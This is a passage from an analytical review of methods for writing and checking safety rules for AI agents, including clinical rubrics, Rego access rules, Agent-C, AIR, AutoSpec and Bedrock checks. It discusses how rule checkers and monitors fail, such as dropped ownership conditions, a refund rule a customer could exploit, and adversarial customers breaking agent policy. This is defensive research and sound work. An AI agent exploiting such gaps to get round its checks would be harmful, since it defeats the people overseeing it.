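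Some of the novelty may have come from the tool's suggestions rather than the experts. The experts accepted every statement that PolicyPad suggested, while the plain editor made no suggestions. One participant said the suggestions gave the group ideas even when they weren't quite right. Accepting such suggestions is reasonable during brainstorming, but accepting all of them is a poor sign for a safety review, especially since people in the reading experiments tended to accept faulty specifications. Participants also rarely challenged each other, perhaps out of politeness.

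Ratings by other experts come closer to measuring accuracy, and they showed no significant difference between the tools. But with average ratings this high and only eight groups, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The raters also judged the text of the policies, not the replies a model gave when it followed them.

Different groups also wanted different things from the model, so a policy that matches one group's intent may conflict with another's. Some mental-health experts thought the model could act somewhat like a therapist, and others did not. Legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest actions to the user, though lawyers in an earlier study had unanimously opposed this.

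Researchers could measure accuracy by asking the experts to decide the right response to each of a set of new conversations, then checking how often a model with their policy gives that response. The comment-filter experiment did something similar with its 100 marked comments. For now, PolicyPad is good evidence that experts have useful knowledge that published policies lack, and that examples help them express it.

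### Physician-written criteria for health answers

Physicians have written specifications on a much larger scale for HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. For each conversation, they wrote criteria, each with a point value, for what a good reply should contain or avoid. This resembles a Given-When-Then scenario, with the conversation as the starting situation (Given), the model's reply as the action (When) and the criteria as the expected results (Then). Most criteria apply to only one conversation, just as a scenario covers only one case.

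*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per answer. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and the rest came from a shared set that physicians had agreed on. About 30% described something to avoid.

Physicians also checked whether models' replies met 34 of the shared criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 186 physicians made 60,896 such judgements on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. This may sound low, but physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time. If two physicians gave that answer 77% of the time at random, they would disagree in

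2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35%

of cases. The real physicians therefore eliminated only a little over a third of the disagreement that chance would produce, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36. This estimate is rough because some cases had more than two judges and pass rates differ between criteria.

Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about how the model expresses uncertainty to 30% for criteria about whether it asks for missing information. Experts in the PolicyPad study especially wanted models to ask for missing information. Experts may agree that a model should ask more questions but disagree about whether a particular reply asked enough.

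These physicians were all applying existing criteria. They would have had more to disagree about if they had also written the criteria. "Intent match" therefore needs a named author or group whose intent the rule should match, since no rule can match the intent of physicians who want different things.

Disagreement between physicians also limits how closely an automatic grader can match their judgements. In a check for *Does the Citation Matter?*, GPT-4.1 graded replies against the shared criteria and scored 0.71 against the physicians' judgements (the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met"). Even a perfect grader could not reach 1, because it can't agree with both physicians when they contradict each other.

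Vague wording probably explains some of the disagreement. *ExecRubrics* (2026) summarises earlier research on assessment, which found that people interpret vague criteria differently or fall back on a general impression. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful way to reduce this problem. Two of its 14 clinicians set the scope and principles, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the medical evidence behind them, and two settled disputes. Each criterion had to describe a single expected or prohibited behaviour, and its weight depended on clinical importance and possible harm. A hospital could divide the work of writing an agent's rules in the same way, although few clinics could assign 14 clinicians to it.

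### From answers to actions

HealthBench grades a model's answers. An agent that refills prescriptions could explain a drug's risks perfectly and then send the wrong dose, and criteria that grade only the explanation would not detect the error.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) covers more of what an agent does, including how it uses a patient's data and what it decides and does. Its 102 criteria come from consultation with a clinical team and a literature review, and a panel of language models applies all of them to every conversation. Certain violations, such as missing emergency symptoms or inventing patient data, result in a score of 1 however good the rest of the conversation was. General criteria like these can cover cases that nobody wrote down, but they leave more to the judgement of the models that apply them.

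In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote criteria for evaluating Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical appointments and turns them into updates to the patient's record, including structured entries for diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests. They wrote separate criteria for each of 823 cases, most of them from real appointments, with two clinicians working independently on each case.

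A set of criteria, or rubric, gives each criterion i a positive weight wᵢ. A language model decides how well a note satisfies the criterion, as a number sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the score is the weighted average:

S = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The study used an unusually direct check that each rubric captured the clinician's intent. Before writing a rubric, the clinician compared three to five notes that different versions of the agent had produced for the same case, and picked the best and the worst. Once the rubric was written, the model used it to score both notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

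The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 (53%) passed. Some of the failures may have been early drafts that their authors then improved, or errors by the scoring model. Even so, clinicians often wrote criteria that failed to reproduce their own choice between two notes they had just read. In a companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), the clinicians gave a confidence rating of 4 out of 5 that their rubrics captured what "correct" should mean. One reviewer nevertheless found the rubrics "very generic".

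Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems. If scores are stable and ties are rare, a rubric unrelated to the clinician's judgement will still rank two notes correctly about half the time. Clinicians also saw both notes before writing their rubrics, so they could fit the criteria to those notes. Shah and colleagues report that the best notes scored far higher than the worst on the 1,646 rubrics they used, but they had already excluded every rubric for which this was not true.

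A better test is whether two clinicians' rubrics rank other notes in the same order. For each version of the agent, the researchers compared the two rankings of ten notes per case. They used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of notes ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. In the later experiments, tau was between 0.38 and 0.43. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics ordered about 70% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Most notes were good by then, so small differences often decided the order. The clinicians may have agreed more about serious mistakes.

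Clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, so two rubrics for each of the 823 cases would take roughly 500 hours, which is manageable for a company but would be a burden for a small clinic. The company that makes Hyperscribe led the study, and it has an interest in a method that shows its product improving. The results also have limited meaning for safety because the study assessed whether the record accurately captured the appointment, not whether a prescription in it was a good decision.

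The scoring formula also wouldn't suit the refill rule. Every criterion in these rubrics begins with "Reward for", and none has a negative weight. Suppose a pharmacist writes five equally weighted criteria for a refill, including one that the agent waited for approval. An agent that sends oxycodone without approval but meets the other four scores 80%. She could give approval a larger weight, but the other criteria would still partly offset the violation. For a ban, she needs a separate condition that fails the whole run, like the critical violations in *PatientAgentBench*.

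## Specifications drafted or learned by machine

The pharmacist could have a language model write a formal rule that a machine can apply. She would give the model whatever she already has, such as a sentence, a regulation, or a record of the refills she approved and refused, and review the resulting rule before the clinic connected it to the agent. This would save her most of the writing, but she would still have to check the rule, and people who check formal rules tend to accept faulty ones.

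Researchers have asked people to rate machine-written specifications, run automated tests on them, and counted how often an agent misbehaves when the specifications are enforced. None of these methods directly measures whether a rule matches its author's intent.

### Ratings of generated scenarios

In *From Law to Gherkin*, University of Ottawa researchers had two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each turn the same 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin specifications. Ten software students each rated 12 of the 60 specifications on five-point scales, so every specification had two raters.

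| Quality | Share of 120 ratings in the top two categories |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 100% |
| Relevance to the provision | 95% |
| Completeness | 94% |
| One purpose per scenario | 93% |
| Time saved | 92% |

These ratings are high partly because the second-best category for completeness, "mostly complete", allows minor omissions. Only 75% of the ratings were "fully complete". The students left 105 comments, 64 of which pointed out possible problems. In 25 comments, students reported that the model had left out a requirement, a clause or a variant such as a type of meat.

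One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. In the generated scenario, the system will not record a measurement unless the liquid is at 20 °C, and it displays a warning that is not in the law. One student pointed out that it would make more sense for an inspector to measure the liquid at its current temperature and calculate its volume at 20 °C. A food inspector would probably notice the mistake at once, because nobody takes the measurement the way the scenario describes.

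Another provision concerns imported food whose label names a Canadian company. "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food came from. The generated scenarios require the label to show the company's name, but they omit the "Imported by" wording. Each scenario looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to check the law to see what is missing.

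The researchers consider omissions the most serious risk, and they are probably right. If the scenarios leave out a clause and developers build their tests from them, software that ignores that clause will pass every test. In this study, reviewers could compare the scenarios with a written law, clause by clause. The pharmacist can't do this if her rule exists only in her head, so she should write it in prose before a model drafts anything.

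The students knew Gherkin but were not food-safety experts, and they had no correct answers to compare the specifications with, so nobody knows how many errors both raters missed. Statistical tests did not find that either rater in a pair gave consistently higher ratings, but the two could still have noticed different faults.

A yes-or-no judgement of correctness is a stricter measure. Judges rated 88% of Quan and colleagues' machine-written specifications correct, though these judges weren't domain experts either.

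### Access rules that lose a condition

Errors are easier to count in access-control rules, which state who may do what to which record. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had Claude translate such rules from English into Rego, a language many companies use to control access to their systems. They started with 372 statements from an existing dataset and compared translation from a single prompt with translation in stages.

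One error they describe concerns a rule about "the assigned nurse", meaning the nurse responsible for a particular patient. A model may translate this as

```
input.subject.role == "nurse"
```

which is true of every nurse in the hospital. A better translation would compare the person with the record, for example:

```
input.subject.id == input.resource.assigned_nurse_id
```

Both lines are valid code, so a syntax checker will accept either. An engineer who sees only the first line has no reason to object. The person who wrote "assigned" would object, but only if she could read the code or see what happens when another nurse opens the record.

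Models also drop ownership conditions. "Patients may view their own records" then becomes a rule that lets every patient view every record.

Rego rules usually refuse everything by default and then list what they allow. Given a ban, the model often wrote only the default refusal, with no rule explicitly denying the action. That works only if no other rule allows the action. Suppose the clinic bans sending controlled drugs without approval, and another rule allows the agent to send refills. If the ban exists only as a default, the refill rule overrides it, and the agent can send an oxycodone refill without approval.

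Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy looked for these faults in the 77 statements for which both methods produced code:

| Statements with the right kind of rule or condition | Single prompt | Staged method |
|---|---|---|
| Active ban | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The single prompt got five of eight bans wrong (62.5%) and dropped three of five ownership conditions (60%). These results show that the errors occur, but the sample is too small to show how common they are. According to the paper's text, the staged method reduced these failures to zero, but the paper's table shows that one ban was still missing.

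The staged method works as follows:

1. The model splits the text into separate rules. For example, if a sentence lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them, the model turns it into one permission and one ban.
2. It extracts six parts from each rule: the decision (allow or deny), the person, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose.
3. A program compares these parts with a list of names that the organisation uses, and stops if the person, action or resource is missing.
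4. The model writes the Rego code, using only names from the list. Other programs check that the code compiles and follows the usual style, and return any errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction.
5. Ordinary code searches the original English for ownership phrases such as "their own records" and for status words such as "pending". If the Rego lacks a matching condition, the model has to add one.
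6. The system generates tests of what the rule should allow and refuse, and runs them.

The fifth step explains much of the improvement in the table because it checks for two of the faults the researchers counted. It doesn't check for every kind of condition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to add time conditions such as "during business hours", and a condition such as "unless a pharmacist has approved that request" would need its own check.

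The single prompt produced code that passed every automated check for 15.3% of the 372 statements, and the staged method did so for 50.3%. When the single prompt failed, it usually returned no code. The staged method rejected 166 statements because it couldn't identify a person, action or resource, although the dataset's annotations contain all three for every statement. These failures take up time but are relatively safe, because someone will notice that a rule is missing.

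Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that code can pass the checks without having the intended meaning. The tests come from the same six parts as the code, so if the model reads "the assigned nurse" as "nurse", the tests will expect every nurse to have access. The system also adjusts its tests to fit the generated code. If a test request that should succeed lacks a value the code requires, a program adds it. If a request should fail, a program makes sure the request breaks a condition in the code, so this step can't test a condition that the model left out. The researchers propose having a different model or a person write the tests.

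They chose Rego partly because they think non-technical users can read and validate it, but did not test this. The pharmacist would do better to write a few test requests herself before she sees the code.

Rules about order and time are probably harder to translate than access rules, because most access rules concern a single request. On the planning benchmark in Dantas and colleagues' survey, even the best translations into temporal logic had the right meaning only about a third of the time.

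### Why equal scores don't show equal meaning

Another way to evaluate a generated rule is to give it to an agent. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, uses a logic solver to check whether each tool call an agent proposes would break the rules, given the agent's trace so far. If it would, the agent has to generate a different call.

The researchers wrote one set of rules for a retail agent by hand and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another from the shop's English-language policy. They tested both sets with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. With either set, the agent followed the policy in 100% of tasks (conformance), and both followed it and completed the task in 42.11% (utility). Without any checker, the same agent's conformance was only 23% and its utility was 11%.

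The generated rules were clearly useful to this agent, and the researchers conclude that language models can make the system easier to adopt by turning prose policies into formal rules. But identical scores don't show that the two sets of rules are equivalent. The generated set contained extra checks, which the researchers considered harmless because rules for other tools already covered them.

Perfect conformance is less informative than it seems because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules. Any set of rules, even an empty one, will therefore score 100% if the agent is judged by those same rules.

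Utility doesn't settle the question either, because it is a total, and two sets of rules can reach 42.11% by succeeding on different tasks. The comparison of generated and hand-written rules also included only ordinary customers, who rarely try to do something that a permissive rule would wrongly allow. In the paper's other results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a checker followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24% of tasks with a customer who was trying to break it.

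A rule from the same paper shows what an ordinary benchmark might miss. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The hand-written rule is

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

where the two bars mean "or". The researchers call this a faithful translation. However, the second line checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", and not that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Another rule or the refund tool may check this. If neither does, a customer could send a refund to someone else's card, and the benchmark would reveal it only if a simulated customer tried. A shop manager who knows the policy could suggest that test without being able to read the rule.

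Let L(R) again stand for the set of all runs that obey the rules R. Two sets of rules have the same meaning only if

L(R₁) = L(R₂)

A benchmark samples a few of these runs. If the two sets disagree on 1% of tasks, there is about a 31% chance (0.99¹¹⁵) that 115 randomly chosen tasks include no disagreement.

For many rule languages, a solver can search directly for a run that obeys one set of rules and breaks the other. This could help the pharmacist even if nobody has written a reference version by hand. Two models could each translate her sentence, and the solver could find a run on which the translations differ, such as one where the agent sends two refills after one approval. She would only have to decide whether that run is acceptable. The method misses a mistake that both models make.

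### Rules that are too specific or too broad

Generated rules did somewhat worse than hand-written ones in a larger test. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that deals with an agent's mistakes after they happen. Each rule contains the name of the tool that activates it, a description of an incident in ordinary English, and instructions for repairing the damage. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it should delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. The agent itself decides whether the description fits what has just happened.

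The researchers wrote one set of rules by hand and had GPT-5 write the other. They gave it a description of each agent, three hand-written rules as samples, and examples of risky tasks from the benchmarks, and they used its rules without correcting them. The figures for hand-written rules are totals of the paper's separate results for each type of risk.

| Share of incidents detected | Hand-written rules | Rules written by GPT-5 |
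|---|---|---|
| Agent that writes code | 95.6% of 567 | 84.6% of 557 |
| Household robot in simulation | 100% of 143 | 96.0% of 149 |
| Agent that uses a web browser | 93.6% of 47 | 88.6% of 44 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that generated rules can be nearly as effective as rules written by developers. That seems fair for the robot and the browser agent, where the gaps are small and could be partly due to chance. For the code agent, though, the generated rules missed 15.4% of incidents and the hand-written ones missed 4.4%, so a clinic that switched to generated rules might miss three or four times as many.

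Some generated rules were too specific to the examples. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave doesn't cover other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire, which could also stop the robot from heating a potato. The hand-written rules caused no false alarms in 85 safe tasks with the robot and the browser agent, but the researchers report no false-alarm figure for the generated rules. The detection rates in the table therefore don't show how often overly broad rules would block safe tasks.

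A domain expert could catch these errors, since the rules are in plain English. A safety officer who reads "metal fork" will probably think of spoons and foil. She may be less able to judge the proposed repairs. GPT-5's repairs sometimes required the agent to restore a deleted file, which was often impossible, and only someone who knows the agent's tools would recognise this. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check and correct generated rules.

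Their own system also writes rules without such a check. After the agent deals with an incident, it writes a rule that blocks similar plans, and the system adds the rule automatically. In the paper's example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders, which someone may later have a good reason to do. A clinic could let such a rule take effect at once and have a person review it the next day, since a temporary block is usually safer than a repeated incident.

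### Learning revisions from approved and rejected runs

The expert may not need to write even a sentence. *AutoSpec* starts with existing rules and revises them by using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It also needs a library of yes/no facts about each event in a run, such as whether the agent is deleting a system file or whether a robot is near a source of heat. Each fact is a small program, and the two libraries in the study contained between 16 and 24 facts. AutoSpec then repeats these steps:

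1. It applies the current rules to every labelled run. A run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any event in it. AutoSpec collects the false alarms (safe runs that the rules flagged) and the misses (unsafe runs that they didn't).
2. It passes these mistakes to a program for inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples. The program looks for the simplest combination of facts that is true of every miss and of no false alarm. The answer has the form (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ …) ∨ (q₁ ∧ q₂ ∧ …) ∨ …, where each letter is a fact from the library.
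3. It uses these facts to propose edits. Adding a condition or an exception makes a rule fire less often. Dropping a condition or adding a new rule makes the set fire more often.
4. It tries each edited set of rules on all the labelled runs and keeps the one with the highest F1. If there is a tie, it prefers higher precision, then fewer remaining mistakes, then fewer rules.
5. It stops when the score reaches a target, when no edit improves the score, or after a fixed number of rounds.

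In the paper's running example, the first rule flags every network call. Nine of the resulting false alarms come from package managers, programs that download and install other software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The rules still miss one script that steals login details, because it reaches the network by an indirect route. AutoSpec therefore adds a second rule about reading login details and contacting an outside computer:

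r₀ = network call

r₁ = network call ∧ ¬package manager

r₂ = r₁ ∨ (reads login details ∧ contacts an outside computer)

The result is short and readable, so an expert can object to it. A security engineer might notice that the exception now covers *every* package manager's network calls, including one that downloads malicious software. Nothing in the nine safe examples led AutoSpec to narrow the exception. If a pharmacist repeatedly approves refills for hospice patients after checking each one, AutoSpec might propose to exempt hospice patients from the approval rule. She would surely reject that exception if she saw it, but her approvals alone would not rule it out.

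The researchers tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of a code agent and 100 runs of a simulated household robot:

| | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent, expert's rules | 31 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Code agent, revised rules | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Household robot, expert's rules | 0 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Household robot, revised rules | 4 | 3 | 0.93 |

The expert's rules failed in opposite ways, and AutoSpec largely corrected both. But the robot's results seem to include runs AutoSpec had learned from. The paper describes a separate test set, yet the counts imply 52 unsafe runs, which is all the unsafe robot runs in the study. A second experiment is more convincing because AutoSpec learned from 70% of the tasks and was tested on the other 30%, where its rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the robot. The inductive logic programming was important. When the researchers replaced it with a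 simpler way to rank the facts, the F1 for code fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on the runs used for learning.

Even in the second experiment, the revised rules missed about one in twelve unsafe code runs and one in nine unsafe robot runs. The samples were small, so the true rates could be quite different. AutoSpec also scores rules by F1, which gives a miss and a false alarm about the same weight when the rules are nearly perfect. For opioids, a clinic should use a score that penalises misses much more.

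AutoSpec can choose only from the facts in its library, so a programmer has to add any that are missing. It also applies its rules to one event at a time, so it would need a fact such as "approved for this request" to learn a rule that requires approval before sending. As in AgentSpec, the pharmacist could miss a mistake in the program that checks that fact.

Ten practitioners with machine learning experience compared AutoSpec's rules with explanations from a language model that had classified the same runs. On a five-point scale, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, against 3.45 and 2.73 for the explanations. They saw the correct label for each run and weren't asked to find a faulty rule. The ratings therefore suggest that people who build such systems would like to work with these rules, but they don't establish that a reviewer would spot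 a bad exception, especially a reviewer without machine learning experience, such as a pharmacist.

### Explaining a conflict and leaving the decision to the expert

A model can also help with rules that experts have written themselves. Software can find conflicts between rules in SLEEC, the "when … then … unless" language, but its reports are hard to read. Suppose one rule makes a care robot call for help within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids this call when the emergency level is low. The checker reports the conflict as

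```
<DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock>
```

where each "tock" is one unit of time. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give this report to a language model together with the rules and a description of the robot. The model names the conflicting rules, describes a situation in which they clash, and suggests two ways to fix them.

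Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. One group repaired rules for a care robot with the model's help and then rules for a forest drone without it. The other group did the reverse. Each set of rules had four conflicts, and the groups had up to 25 minutes for each task.

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 4 of 4 fixed in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes |
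| Forest drone | 4 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes |

On average, a repair took about 4.7 minutes with the model and 12.5 without it. Both groups used the model first, so practice should have made the later repairs faster, though fatigue may have slowed them. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because there were two groups. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with syntax errors in the suggested rules.

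This division of labour is sensible because the checker finds the conflict, the model explains it, and the checker then tests the repaired rules, so it will catch any remaining conflict even if the explanation is poor. However, the checker can't test whether the repair is a good one. The experts could remove the conflict above by deleting the ban, in which case the robot calls for help after minor falls, or by deleting the duty to call, in which case it may never call. Both repairs would count as a success in this study. Only the experts can choose between them, and they may be tempted to accept the model's first suggestion when time is short.

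### Testing a translation with questions

Amazon's Bedrock service for building AI applications includes a tool, Automated Reasoning checks, that lets authors test a policy's translation into logic without reading the logic. An author uploads a policy document, and a language model extracts variables, such as whether an employee works full time, and the logical rules that connect them. The author can edit the variables and rules, and can test them by writing example questions and answers and marking which answers the policy should support. When an AI system later answers a real question, a model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks them against the rules.

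Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy in verifying answers, but this figure doesn't measure whether the rules the model extracted are the ones the policy's author wanted.

The example questions could help with that. The pharmacist might ask whether an approval in March allows the agent to send April's refill, and mark "yes" as wrong. If the model had reduced her policy to a single variable, "a pharmacist has approved", the rules would support the wrong answer and she would see the test fail. She could keep the question and rerun it whenever someone changed the policy.

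She or a colleague who knows the work has to write the test questions. If the same model writes the policy's logic and all the test questions, it can make the same mistake in both, as with the access rules. The tool is also better suited to checking a system's answers than its actions. For the refill agent, an engineer would still have to connect the variables to the clinic's records and make sure every attempt to send a refill goes through the check.
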